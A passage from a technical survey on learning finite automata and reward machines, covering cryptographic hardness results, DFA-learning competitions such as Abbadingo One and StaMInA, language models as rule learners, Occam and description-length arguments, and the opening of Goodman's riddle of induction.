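| Factoring Blum integers | a squared number, or N minus it | whether the number before squaring is odd | finding the primes |

In the second case, the eavesdropper needs a non-square to produce negative examples but cannot recognise one. She therefore picks a candidate that is a non-square with probability 1/2 and multiplies random squares by it. If the resulting hypothesis fails a statistical check, she tries another candidate.

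A proof that assumed only P ≠ NP would be more satisfying, since that is a weaker assumption. But Chalermsook and colleagues cite work by Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showing that many standard ways of deriving the hardness of improper learning from NP-hard problems would work only if the polynomial hierarchy collapsed, which most complexity theorists think very unlikely.

### More labels per trace

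A record might also show, after every event, which next events could still lead to a reward. With these labels, one successful trace is enough to identify a task that requires particular events at particular positions. *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting* (Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade, 2025) reports that the same group was wrong to claim in 2023 that such labels make DFAs learnable in polynomial time.

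The proof starts from a hard task on traces of N events and adds one event. The new task gives a reward if the last event is a coffee (c) or if the original task would have rewarded the first N events. Before the Nth event, both c and o can always still lead to a reward, because the trace can end in c, so the extra labels carry no information. The only informative label comes after N events. It shows whether o would earn the reward, which is the same as the original label. A fast learner for the richer record would therefore also give a fast learner for the original task.

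### Large automata, unusual traces, no questions

The DFAs in Kearns and Valiant's proof are very large. For a 2,048-bit RSA key, one copy of the input has about 4.2 million bits, and the DFA has at least that many states. If the numbers of states and event types are fixed, trying every table takes polynomial time, so the theorem does not prevent learning the coffee task.

The traces in Kearns and Valiant's result are also unusual, because they are all repeated ciphertexts. The result leaves open whether DFAs are learnable when every trace of a given length is equally likely, a question Pitt posed in 1989. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) shows that they are not, under an assumption about simple generators of random-looking bits. The automata it shows to be hard are still specially constructed.

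The third restriction, that the learner receives traces and cannot ask for others, matters most in practice. In 1987 Angluin gave a polynomial-time algorithm that learns DFAs using membership queries, which request the label of any trace the learner chooses. With these queries, the algorithm can test directly whether a continuation distinguishes two histories. It also uses queries that check whether its current guess is right, but random examples can replace those. The cryptographic argument fails when membership queries are allowed, because the eavesdropper would have to answer them. She can label messages that she encrypted herself, but the learner might ask about someone else's ciphertext, or about a trace whose copies differ from one another, and she cannot label those without the key.

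Kharitonov and Angluin prove in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* that, under the same three assumptions, nondeterministic automata and intersections of several DFAs remain hard to learn even with membership queries. A single small DFA cannot check that all the copies in a trace agree, because it would have to remember the entire first copy. An intersection of DFAs can do this by having each DFA check one bit, so queries about inconsistent traces always get the answer "no". Meng and colleagues look for such an intersection when they split a task into smaller requirements.

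### Learners that see only averages

Another line of work restricts the learner instead of assuming that a cipher is secure. A statistical-query learner chooses a quantity computed from a trace and its label, and receives the average of that quantity to within a tolerance τ, but never sees individual traces. Many noise-tolerant algorithms work this way, as does gradient training of neural networks with large batches or low-precision gradients.

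One task that is hard for statistical-query learners rewards a trace of N events if the number of coffees at certain secret positions is odd. A DFA with 2N + 1 states can represent this task. Any two different choices of positions give the same label on exactly half of all traces, so averages over traces give almost no information about which choice is right. A learner that sees individual traces can find the positions by solving linear equations. Statistical-query hardness is therefore a weaker result than Kearns and Valiant's, and it does not apply to methods such as RPNI that compare individual traces.

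*On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (Giapitzakis, Fountoulakis and colleagues, October 2025) proved the first such bound for semiautomata, which have states and transitions but no start state or accepting states. The learner must predict the final state from the starting state and the events, both chosen uniformly at random. For each machine in the construction, coin flips decide whether each event swaps two states or does nothing. This gives N! machines with N states, using on the order of N³ ln N event types and traces of length on the order of N² ln N.

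With high probability, any two of these machines end in the same state after T events with probability within (1 − 1/(2N))ᵀ of 1/N, the rate at which two unrelated guesses would agree. For ten states there are 3,628,800 machines, and after 295 events the deviation is below one in 3.6 million. A statistical-query learner therefore needs either more than polynomially many queries or more than polynomially precise answers. The difficulty comes entirely from the transitions, since there are no hidden rewards.

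### Random automata

These proofs use machines, traces or both that are chosen to be difficult. Lang's experiments suggest that DFAs with random transitions and accepting states are easier. In 1993 Freund, Kearns and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm for automata with arbitrary transitions but random state labels, where the learner watches a random walk and sees a label after every event. Random labels make it likely that a short continuation distinguishes any two states, and a random walk soon covers all the short continuations. The cryptographic DFAs, by contrast, reveal nothing until the last event.

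Giapitzakis and colleagues cite a 2010 result that statistical-query learners fail on random DFAs if an adversary chooses the distribution of traces. They describe learning random DFAs from uniformly random traces as an open problem. Fish and Reyzin conjectured in 2017 that random DFAs are hard to learn in the PAC model.

### The assumptions after the attacks of 2026

Anyone who can factor N can also decrypt RSA messages and recognise squares modulo N, so a polynomial-time factoring algorithm would make all three of Kearns and Valiant's assumptions false. It would not produce a learner for DFAs, because their proof only shows how to turn a learner into a code-breaker. AI systems found several new attacks on ciphers in 2026, and rumours spread in November that one of them had broken RSA. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that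 the rumours were false.

The result closest to the assumptions came from Cogentic, a Google system of AI agents. *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day* (Faisal, 2026) reports its proof that a deterministic algorithm can factor any whole number in L[1/3] time, improving on the best proven bound since 1992, L[1/2]. L[1/3] time still grows faster than any polynomial in the number of digits. In *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (BigGo Finance, 2026), the security executive Charles Guillemet says the work establishes the speed of the existing number field sieve and does not provide a faster attack.

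Google DeepMind's agents also made 1024-bit RSA keys cheaper to attack, though keys of 2048 bits and more remain secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). Attacks on particular key sizes do not affect the theorem, which depends on how the difficulty of an attack grows with key size.

Kearns and Valiant's theorem does not rely on any of the problems targeted by the other attacks. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on the signature scheme HAWK and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. The November result behind the rumours was a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, considers the algorithm impractical for now, even on a large quantum computer. Kearns and Valiant's own assumptions have been known to be vulnerable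 to quantum computers since Peter Shor found a fast quantum factoring algorithm in 1994, so their theorem limits only learners that run on conventional computers.

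## What DFA learning competitions showed

The hardness results concern worst-case samples and specially constructed automata. Since 1997, researchers have also run competitions on more ordinary problems. The organisers usually generate automata, publish labelled strings from each one and ask entrants to label new strings.

### Abbadingo One

Kevin Lang and Barak Pearlmutter ran Abbadingo One over the internet from March to November 1997, with prizes of $1,024. *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition* (Lang, Pearlmutter and Price, 1998) reports that earlier tests of learning methods had mostly used tiny automata. Abbadingo had sixteen problems, one for each combination of four automaton sizes (about 64, 128, 256 and 512 states) and four amounts of training data.

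A program generated each target of size n by creating 5n/4 states with two random transitions each, keeping those reachable from a random start state, and making each state accepting or rejecting with equal probability. The training strings were drawn at random, without repeats, from all strings of up to 2 log₂ n + 3 symbols. For n = 64, there are 65,535 possible strings of up to 15 symbols.

The organisers chose amounts of training data between two bounds. For the lower bound, there are roughly 2ⁿn²ⁿ/(n−1)! different DFAs with n states over two symbols, and s labels can distinguish at most 2ˢ of them, so a 64-state target needs at least 542 labels. The upper bound for 64 states, 4,456 strings, came from Lang's earlier experiments, in which Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin's algorithm worked with that much data. The organisers spaced the four amounts evenly above the lower bound, at 1,521, 2,499,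 3,478 and 4,456 strings. Problems with the largest amount were for practice, which left twelve official problems.

Entrants labelled 1,800 new strings per problem and submitted their answers to a server, which reported only whether at least 99% were correct. An exact score would have let entrants improve their answers by trial and error.

About 25 participants submitted answers and solved nine of the twelve problems. By the end of March, Hugues Juillé had solved four of the smaller ones with a parallel search that was too slow for large automata. In May, Rodney Price solved three larger ones with a new way of choosing which states to merge, including a 512-state target with 60,000 training strings. Juillé then used Price's idea to solve two more. Price and Juillé won jointly, Price for the largest target and Juillé for a 64-state target with the sparsest data.

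### Merging where the evidence is strongest

RPNI tries state merges in a fixed order and accepts a merge if it causes no label conflicts. In a sparse sample, the absence of conflicts is weak evidence that a merge is correct, because there may be hardly any labels to compare. A wrong merge also imposes false constraints on later merges, so early errors lead to more errors.

Price's algorithm, evidence-driven state merging (EDSM), makes the highest-scoring merge first. When folding combines several labelled states of the prefix tree, each label after the first adds a point to the merge's score if it agrees with the first. A single disagreement rules out the merge.

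In the ten-trace coffee sample, merging o with the start state scores three points, because it groups ε, o and oo, which are all negative, and co and oco, which are positive. Merging cc with oo scores one point, because both are negative and the merge compares no other labels. This second merge is wrong, since an agent with two coffees only has to visit the office, while an agent with none still has to fetch one. EDSM makes the three-point merge first, which puts oo in the start state. Merging cc with oo would then group cco, which is positive, with o, which is negative, so EDSM rejects it.

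Price estimated how much evidence EDSM needs to choose merges correctly. Learning a 64-state DFA over two symbols takes at most 65 merges. If each label check has an even chance of exposing a wrong merge, ten checks per merge make all 65 correct with a probability of about 93%. In the three official 64-state problems, ordered from the densest sample to the sparsest, the best first merges scored 19, 13 and 5 points. By this estimate, EDSM should solve the first two problems but not the third, which matches the results. Juillé solved the third by adding a search over the first few merges.

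After the competition, Lang and colleagues tested an early version of EDSM on 100 new instances of each problem. These are the median error rates for 64 states, where guessing gives 50%:

| Training strings | Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin's algorithm | EDSM |
|---|---|---|
| 1,521 | 48% | 48% |
| 2,499 | 42% | 0.4% |
| 3,478 | 7% | 0.1% |
| 4,456 | 0.05% | 0.04% |

With fewer than a thousand extra strings, EDSM went from chance-level to near-perfect accuracy. The threshold is just as sharp for larger targets. With 512 states, the median error fell from 50% with 32,500 strings to 0.04% with 60,000.

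Near the threshold, chance plays a large part. Of 1,000 problems with 2,000 strings each, one version of EDSM reached 99% accuracy on 379 and a faster version on 311. Running both and keeping the smaller DFA raised the count to 423, which is some evidence for preferring small automata when the target is random.

The three problems with 128, 256 and 512 states and the sparsest data remained open. Abbadingo's *data sets* page still lists them as unsolved, though its latest entry is from July 1997, and no solution seems to have been published. Progress has continued on new problems of the smallest size, 64 states. *Learning DFAs from sparse data* (Guillaumier, 2020) reports that, at the sparsest density, EDSM finds a low-error DFA about 15% of the time, while the three alternatives it proposes succeed about 26%, 43% and 56% of the time. The best of them, also described in *Learning DFAs by Evolving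 Short Sequences of Merges* (Guillaumier and Abela, 2021), evolves short sequences of initial merges, completes each one with EDSM, and scores the sequence by the size of the resulting DFA.

### How task automata differ from random ones

These thresholds do not carry over to task automata. Most hand-written reward machines have far fewer than 64 states, so on size alone they would need less data. But the coin-flip labels make each string more informative than it would be for a typical task automaton, because two different states disagree on about half of all continuations.

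A task with several ordered steps may reward very few traces. Suppose that only 1% of the continuations from any state earn the reward. Two states then disagree on at most 2% of continuations, so ten checks detect a wrong merge with a probability of at most 18%. With coin-flip labels, the probability would be 99.9%, and matching it here would take about 340 checks. EDSM's scores can therefore be misleading on such a task, since a wrong merge may pass dozens of checks because nearly every label is negative.

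In *A Framework for the Competitive Evaluation of Model Inference Techniques*, Walkinshaw, Bogdanov and colleagues examined 20 models of real software systems. Most states had only one or two transitions in and out, but there were usually one or two hubs with many, such as a main menu. Software models also have many possible events, so nearly all random strings are invalid, and a program that rejects everything would look accurate when tested on them.

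Their competition, StaMInA (2010), used 100 generated targets of about 50 states that imitate these features. The number of event types ranged from 2 to 50, and entrants received all, half, a quarter or an eighth of the training data. The strings came from random walks through the target. The score was the harmonic mean of the share of positive strings accepted and the share of negative strings rejected, so a program that rejects everything scores zero.

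The winner was DFASAT, which Heule and Verwer describe in *Software Model Synthesis using Satisfiability Solvers*. It first merges states greedily, preferring states that share the same possible next events. As merging proceeds, there is too little data per state for this to work well, so a SAT solver completes the DFA. DFASAT repeats the process with some randomness to collect about 100 DFAs, and accepts a string if at least 10% of them do. Some problems had hundreds of good solutions, none accurate enough alone, but the vote reached 99% accuracy.

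| Event types | EDSM, all data | DFASAT, all data | EDSM, one eighth | DFASAT, one eighth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

The preference for states with similar next events helps most when there are many event types, because two states are then unlikely to share next events by chance. It does little for tasks with two events. The large-alphabet problems also had fewer duplicate training strings, which probably contributed to the gap. The method suits one kind of automaton, so its success is evidence for matching a learner's assumptions to the domain. A learner of reward machines would need its own assumptions.

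### Noisy labels, unlabelled traces and trained networks

Other contests changed the training data. In 2004, the GECCO conference on evolutionary computation held a contest on learning DFAs from noisy data, announced by Lucas (2004) with a $100 prize. Wrong labels are a serious problem for state merging. If cco were wrongly labeled negative in the ten-trace coffee sample, RPNI would make the same mistake as when that trace was missing. *Learning deterministic finite automata with a smart state labeling evolutionary algorithm* describes a method that evolves only the transition table, then gives each state the label that best fits the data. A few wrong labels need not change the result, because the correct ones can outnumber them.

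PAutomaC (2012) gave entrants no negative strings and asked them to estimate the probability of each string (Verwer, Eyraud and de la Higuera, 2013, *PAUTOMAC*). The 48 artificial problems had 5 to 75 states, 4 to 24 symbols and either 20,000 or 100,000 training strings. Sixteen of the 38 registered participants submitted solutions. The winning team, Shibata–Yoshinaka, averaged over many randomly sampled models instead of selecting one, but a state-merging entry from team Llorens did slightly better on deterministic targets.

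*FlexFringe* (Verwer and Hammerschmidt, 2022) presents a toolkit that grew out of DFASAT and can learn from successful traces alone. It merges two states if their continuations have similar probability distributions. In one example, it learns exactly the rule "begins with a and ends with b" from 20 strings that follow it. Using frequencies as evidence avoids Gold's negative result, but carries the usual risk of mistaking a demonstrator's habits for rules.

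Entrants in the 2023 TAYSIR competition had to extract simpler models from neural networks already trained on sequences (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, *TAYSIR Competition*, 2023). *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (2023) outlines the winning entry, which treats the network as a black box and tests it. Unlike a fixed record of traces, a network can answer membership queries.

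### Neural networks and missing short strings

MLRegTest, a benchmark by van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues (2023), covers 1,800 regular languages from 16 classes. In *Benchmarking State-Merging Algorithms for Learning Regular Languages*, Soubki and Heinz (2023) ran state-merging algorithms on 1,140 of these languages and compared them with neural networks. The table shows average accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50.

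| Method | 1,000 strings | 10,000 strings | 100,000 strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPNI | 58.9 | 62.6 | 65.0 |
| EDSM | 60.7 | 63.8 | 65.5 |
| Transformer | 63.7 | 70.4 | 74.9 |
| Two-layer LSTM (a recurrent network) | 68.2 | 77.0 | 86.4 |
| EDSM with about 870 short strings added | 75.6 | 78.4 | 81.1 |

The original training strings all have at least 20 symbols, so the prefix tree has no labels near its root, where state merging makes its first decisions. Adding short strings improved EDSM by about 15 points. It did better with fewer than 2,000 strings in total than with 100,000 long ones. Soubki and Heinz did not give the networks the extra strings, so it is unclear which method is better on equal data.

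Traces that record the reward after every event automatically supply such short labelled strings for learning a task automaton, whereas traces that record only whether the whole episode succeeded are more like the original MLRegTest data.

The test strings include pairs that differ by a single edit, with only one string in each pair belonging to the language. The state-merging algorithms averaged about 54% accuracy on these strings, compared with about 70% on random strings. A learned automaton can therefore score well on random strings and still misclassify strings near the boundary of the task.

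### Language models as learners

Large language models can also infer rules from examples. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) tested models up to GPT-5 on random three-state DFAs over three symbols. In one task, the model saw a string of 30 symbols with the label after each of the first 29 and had to predict the last label. All the models did worse than a simple program that looks up what followed the same few symbols earlier in the string. The main prompts did not mention automata, so the test measured whether the models would find the pattern without being told what kind to look for.

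*HyGenar* (2025) tested eight models on 540 problems, each of which required writing a grammar from three positive and three negative examples. Most of the models did poorly, and other tests from 2025 also found weaknesses.

*Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which a language model proposes a regular expression, another way to write a regular language. A checker that has the true expression returns strings on which the two expressions disagree, and the model tries again. This feedback raised success on the hardest problems in two benchmarks from 3.2% to 38.1% and from 38.9% to 74.1%. Without a limit on complexity, the models often produced overly specific expressions. Learning with a checker is much easier than learning from a fixed sample, because the checker can always supply a trace that exposes the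 current mistake.

*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) includes a game in which an agent chooses inputs to an unfamiliar machine and then predicts its outputs. The model Kimi K3 reached the reference score of 100 in its first episode but averaged 54.5 over five episodes. One of the paper's listed lessons is to check, before committing, that all machines consistent with the observations (the version space) predict the same answers.

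Language models have a clearer advantage when the target is a program that people would write. *Trace2ST* (2026) compares a language model with an automata learner on recordings from industrial controllers. The automata learner agreed with 97% of the training trace but 40% of new traces, while the language model agreed with 94% of new traces. With a second training trace, the automata learner reached 44% and the language model 98%.

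The main reason is that controllers use timers. At ten readings per second, an automaton needs 30 states to represent a three-second delay, and it cannot represent a delay that never occurs in the training data. The language model instead writes a single timer instruction. A coffee task in which the drink goes cold after ten minutes would be hard for the same reason, because its automaton is large but its rule is short.

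## Choosing by simplicity: fewest states, Occam learning and description length

Exact solvers return a smallest automaton that fits the sample, and state merging aims for a small one. The usual justification is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation of the evidence. For automata, a counting argument supports this principle.

### When a small fit is evidence

With two event types, there are 31 traces of up to four events and about 2.1 billion ways to label them accept or reject. DFAs with at most three states produce only 1,054 of these labellings. If the labels came from coin flips, the chance that at least one such DFA fitted all of them would be about one in two million. A three-state DFA that fits has therefore almost certainly captured something about how the labels arose.

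This argument holds only with enough traces. The four coffee traces (ε, c, o and co) can be labelled in 16 ways, and some DFA with at most three states fits each labelling. Finding a three-state fit therefore gives no reason to think that the task needs only three states.

If the labels are correct, the true automaton fits the sample, so the smallest consistent automaton is never larger than the true one. The size an exact solver returns is therefore a lower bound, and adding traces can raise it but never lower it. When the bound is below the true size, the solver has merged histories that the task distinguishes, as in the two-state machine that leaves out the coffee. Radu (2025), in *A theoretical analysis of optimal and heuristic methods for DFA learning*, points out the extreme case, a sample whose labels are all the same. Failures alone lead to a one-state machine that never gives reward,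 just as successes alone lead to the machine that always does.

Choosing the machine with the fewest states also leaves ties. All 54 machines that fit the coffee sample have three states, so choosing one requires another rule. Ulyantsev and colleagues keep the machine in its current state after an unrecorded event, so a second coffee is harmless. Radu instead moves it to a permanent rejecting state, so an agent that picks up a second coffee can never earn the reward.

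An exact solver also does not always need less data than a heuristic. The solver needs at least one positive and one negative trace to learn any task that rewards some traces and not others. Radu describes a heuristic that starts by guessing one particular task and keeps that guess until a trace contradicts it. If the guess is right, a single trace is enough.

### Short hypotheses that fit many traces

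In 1987 Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth turned the counting argument into a theorem about prediction. Only about 2ᵇ hypotheses can be written in b bits. By the bound for finite classes in the section on cryptographic limits, a b-bit hypothesis that fits 20 × (0.69b + 3) random traces has at most 5% error, with 95% confidence. For a ten-state DFA over two events, b is about 76, which gives the same 1,120 traces as counting transition tables.

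The length of the hypothesis may also grow with the sample, and the theorem allows for this. The textbook chapter *Occam's Razor* defines an Occam algorithm as one that always returns a consistent hypothesis of at most

(n · s)^α · m^β bits,

where m is the number of examples, n is their length, s is the size of the true concept in bits, and α and β are constants with β < 1. Such an algorithm compresses the labels, because for large m its hypothesis is shorter than the list of m labels that it reproduces. The theorem states that every efficient Occam algorithm is also an efficient PAC learner.

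The condition β < 1 is weak, but the number of traces required rises steeply as β approaches 1. If an algorithm returns hypotheses of 10√m bits, the bound requires about 19,300 traces for the same 5% error. With 10m^0.9 bits, it requires about 3 × 10²¹. With m bits, no number of traces is enough, as expected, since a table that stores every label in the sample also fits it but predicts nothing about other traces.

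An algorithm that found the smallest consistent DFA would qualify as an Occam algorithm, because its output would never be larger than the true DFA, however large the sample. An algorithm that returned a consistent DFA with at most the square of the minimum number of states would also qualify. For a ten-state task, it might return 100 states, and 19,867 traces would be enough.

### Why this route is closed for DFAs

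Pitt and Warmuth wanted to know whether DFAs are learnable in this way. Their inapproximability theorem shows that, if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an output whose size is polynomial in the size of the smallest consistent DFA alone. An Occam algorithm's output may also grow with the sample, and they could rule out only slow growth of this kind. When the bound is otherwise proportional to the smallest size, they rule out growth slower than the fourteenth root of the sample's total length.

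The wider gap that Chalermsook and colleagues proved rules out the remaining guarantees unless P = NP. Suppose a fast algorithm always returned a DFA with at most opt³ × √n states, where opt is the smallest possible number and n is the total number of events in the sample. If a DFA with n^0.1 states fit the sample, the algorithm would return at most n^0.8 states. If every consistent DFA had at least n^0.9 states, it would return at least n^0.9. The size of its output would therefore distinguish the two kinds of sample, which is NP-hard. The same reasoning covers any bound of the form opt^α × n^β with β < 1.

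Board and Pitt showed in *On the necessity of Occam algorithms* (1992) that a learner cannot predict well without compressing if it outputs a hypothesis from the class and the class is closed under exception lists. Closure means that a fast program can take any hypothesis and a finite list of traces and produce a hypothesis in the class that reverses the labels of exactly those traces. DFAs over a fixed set of events meet this condition, since extra states can check for the listed traces.

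Their construction runs the PAC learner on traces drawn at random from the sample itself. With 10,000 traces and an error setting of 1%, the learner's hypothesis mislabels at most about 100 traces, which the program then patches. The patched hypothesis fits the whole sample, and the patches grow with the number of mistakes rather than the number of traces. If the error setting shrinks slowly enough as the sample grows, this is an Occam algorithm.

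Unlike the original definition, Board and Pitt's version lets an Occam algorithm take the desired confidence as an input and produce longer hypotheses as that confidence rises. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) proves that the converse also holds for the original definition. DFAs therefore have an efficient PAC learner if and only if they have an Occam algorithm.

Pitt and Warmuth's hardness result applies only to learners that must output a DFA. The machines in their proof count events and ignore their order, so a fast algorithm that may output another kind of program can learn to predict the rewards of such a task, even though finding a small DFA for it is hard.

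### Two-part description length

So far, a hypothesis has had to fit every label. The minimum description length (MDL) principle drops this requirement and chooses the hypothesis that minimises the total number of bits needed to write down both the hypothesis and the data encoded with its help.

A DFA with n states over k events has nk transitions, each leading to one of n states, and each state needs one more bit to mark it as accepting or rejecting. The first part therefore costs

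nk log₂ n + n bits.

With two events, describing the machine takes 1 bit for one state, 6 bits for two and 12.5 for three, plus a few bits to state n. The second part can be a list of the traces that the machine mislabels. Identifying e mistakes among m traces takes log₂ C(m, e) bits. Stating e takes the same number of bits for every machine, so the table below omits it.

| Labelled traces | Number of traces | Best one-state machine, bits | Best two-state machine, bits | Coffee machine, bits |
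|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε, c, o and co | 4 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 12.5 |
| All of up to two events | 7 | 3.8 | 8.8 | 12.5 |
| All of up to three events | 15 | 12.6 | 16.4 | 12.5 |
| All of up to four events | 31 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 12.5 |

On the original sample, the shortest description is the machine that never gives a reward, with co listed as a mistake. At 15 traces the coffee machine's description is the same length, and at 31 it is more than 16 bits shorter. The two-state machines are never the best choice, because they take 5 extra bits and avoid too few mistakes to make up for them.

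Tolerating mistakes protects the learner against wrong labels but can also make it miss a real rule. If a third coffee before delivery permanently cancels the order, the task needs five states, which take 28.2 bits to describe. Among the 31 traces of up to four events, this task differs from the ordinary coffee task only on ccco. Listing that trace as a mistake takes 5 bits, so the three-state machine for the ordinary task has the shorter description, at 17.5 bits in total. Among the 63 traces of up to five events, the two tasks differ on five. Listing these takes 22.7 bits, which raises the three-state total to 35.3 bits, so the five-state machine has the shorter description.

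### Description length from successes alone

MDL can also work without negative traces, if the second part encodes the successful traces themselves. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata with Signed Examples* (Smiles, 2021) uses a code in which each state takes 1 bit and each transition takes 2 log₂ n + log₂ k bits, for its two endpoints and its event. At each state along its path, a trace takes log₂ m bits, where m is the number of options there, and stopping counts as an option in an accepting state. Traces therefore take fewer bits to encode under a machine that allows fewer options at each state.

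The one-state machine that accepts everything takes 3 bits to describe, but each step of a trace takes about 1.58 bits to encode because there are always three options (c, o or stop). The coffee machine that ends at the reward takes 19.7 bits to describe, but its traces take only 1 bit per event. For the four successes co, cco, oco and ooco, the one-state machine gives the shorter total, 28.4 bits against 31.7. Adding occo reverses the order, with 36.3 bits for the one-state machine and 35.7 for the coffee machine. These five successes are enough to reject the one-state machine by description length, even though no positive trace can contradict it.

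The code achieves this by assuming that successful traces are random walks through the machine. If the demonstrator just repeats co, two runs are enough to give a machine that rewards only co the shortest total description length.

The machine that gives the shortest description does not always have the fewest states. In one of Smiles's examples, a four-state machine that accepts just the two positive traces gives a total description length of 26.0 bits, while a three-state machine that also fits the negative traces gives 26.9. The three-state machine takes 4.3 fewer bits to describe, but encoding the two traces with it takes 5.2 more. Smiles also shows that a sample can have several equally short descriptions whose machines have almost nothing in common, and argues that there are many such samples.

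A learner that cannot search every machine can replace its current description with a shorter one that fits worse. Adriaans and Vitányi prove this in *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code*, and also prove that the globally shortest description has almost the best fit. Their examples include DFAs learned from positive traces. Only a sufficiently large drop in length guarantees a better model.

MDL is equivalent to choosing the most probable hypothesis under a prior that gives a hypothesis of length L a probability proportional to 2^(−L), so changing the code changes the prior. In the table code, each three-state machine has a prior probability 91 times lower than each two-state machine, because the same total probability is divided among 5,832 three-state tables but only 64 two-state tables.

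### Which size?

For complete DFAs over a fixed set of events, ranking by number of states gives the same order as ranking by number of transitions. The two rankings can differ for reward machines that read several propositions at once and have formulas on their edges.

Suppose a detector reports at each step whether the agent is at the coffee machine, whether it is in the office, whether the lights are on and whether the door is open. By coincidence, the lights were on and the door was closed at every recorded delivery, and this combination never occurred when the agent visited the office without coffee. Two machines then fit the record. One gives a reward for "office and lights on and door closed", and the other requires "coffee machine" first and then gives a reward for "office".

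| Measure of size | Lights machine | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| States | 2 | 3 |
| Edges that lead to a new state | 1 | 2 |
| Conditions on those edges | 3 | 2 |
| Complete transition table, in bits | 34 | 79 |

The coffee machine is simpler only in that its formulas are shorter. This difference depends on the detector's vocabulary, since the other machine would need only one condition if the detector had a single symbol for "in the office with the lights on and the door closed".

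### When the smallest machine remembers too little

All these measures rank machines that reproduce the same rewards. Such a machine can still be of little use to an agent that cannot see everything relevant, as in the cookie example.

In that example, from Toro Icarte and colleagues, a hallway connects three rooms. A button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the green or the blue room, and the agent sees only the room it is in. The detector signals when the agent has eaten a cookie, so a machine with a single state can give the correct reward. But this machine has no memory, so an agent that finds the blue room empty and returns to the hallway has no record of having looked.

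A three-state machine supports an optimal policy, which is to press the button, check the blue room, and go to the green room if the blue one is empty. One could search for such machines by comparing the rewards their best policies earn, but Toro Icarte and colleagues consider this too much computation because it means solving a reinforcement-learning problem for every candidate.

They instead look for a machine whose state makes the future as predictable as the whole history would. They call a reward machine perfect if, for every history,

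Pr(next observation, reward | history) = Pr(next observation, reward | current observation, machine state, action).

An optimal policy for a perfect machine is also optimal for the original problem. In the cookie environment, a perfect machine has four states: no cookie, a cookie in one of the two rooms, a cookie in the green room, and a cookie in the blue room.

Fitting these probabilities directly would take a lot of computation, so the learner checks only which observations can follow which. For each machine state u and current observation σ, let N(u, σ) be the set of observations that immediately follow that pair anywhere in the traces. The learner minimises the sum of log |N(u, σ)| over all steps of all traces. With the one-state machine, an agent in the hallway has five possible next observations: the orange room, or the green or blue room with or without a cookie. If the four-state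 machine has recorded a cookie in the green room, only three remain: the orange room, the green room with a cookie, and the blue room without one.

This criterion ignores rewards, which the learner fills in afterwards from their averages in the traces. A cap on the number of states keeps the machine simple. Without it, a prefix tree would score almost perfectly by memorising the traces. If the cap allows a perfect machine and the agent tries every action with some minimum probability, then every perfect machine within the cap minimises the sum in the limit of unlimited data.

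Wu and colleagues keep the preference for the smallest machine but apply it separately to the reward machine and their transition machine. If an agent must fetch a key, visit a locked toilet and then sit on a sofa, the smallest reward machine has only two states, before and after the toilet visit, and the transition machine handles the key.

### What the guarantee covers

The theorem about Occam algorithms depends on the number of hypotheses, so short hypotheses are useful only because there are few of them. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* shows that the same bound holds for a small set of programs that are nearly all very long. Similarly, one could pick 5,832 ten-state transition tables at random before seeing any data. If one of them fitted 234 random traces, it would have the same guarantee as a three-state table that fitted them, an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence. Probably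 none of them would fit, but the guarantee gives no reason to believe that the true machine is likely to be small.

Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, argues that the theory justifies choosing a simple class of hypotheses in advance, because its members' errors on the sample are a reliable guide to their errors on new examples. The guarantee is relative to that class, so if the true task needs five states and the class stops at three, the learner can at best come close to the best three-state approximation. Prior knowledge therefore has to limit how small the class becomes. A sequel, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026), extends the argument to methods that give up some fit for simplicity, such as MDL.

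A preference for small automata also doesn't help with events that are rare in the sample's distribution. If an agent picks up a second coffee in one attempt out of a thousand, a sample of 234 random attempts has a 79% chance of containing no second coffee. In that case, the automaton in which a second coffee cancels the first fits the sample, has no more states than the true one, and is wrong in at most 0.1% of attempts, far below the 5% error that the guarantee allows. If someone later installs another coffee machine just outside the office door, so that every route to the office crosses it, this automaton will reject every delivery.

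## Goodman's riddle and rule-following

The lights machine and the coffee machine showed that whether one task is simpler than another can depend on which events the detector reports. Nelson Goodman set out a general form of this problem, the new riddle of induction, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He argued that a body of evidence and its logical form cannot settle which generalisations the evidence supports. Saul Kripke later found a related puzzle in Wittgenstein, about what makes it true that a person is following one rule and not another.

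### Green and grue

Goodman pointed out that instances support some generalisations but not others of the same logical form. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, it becomes more credible that other pieces do, but if one man in a room is a third son, it does not become more credible that the others are. This is a problem for the obvious theory of confirmation, which holds that instances support a generalisation, so that each green emerald supports "all emeralds are green".

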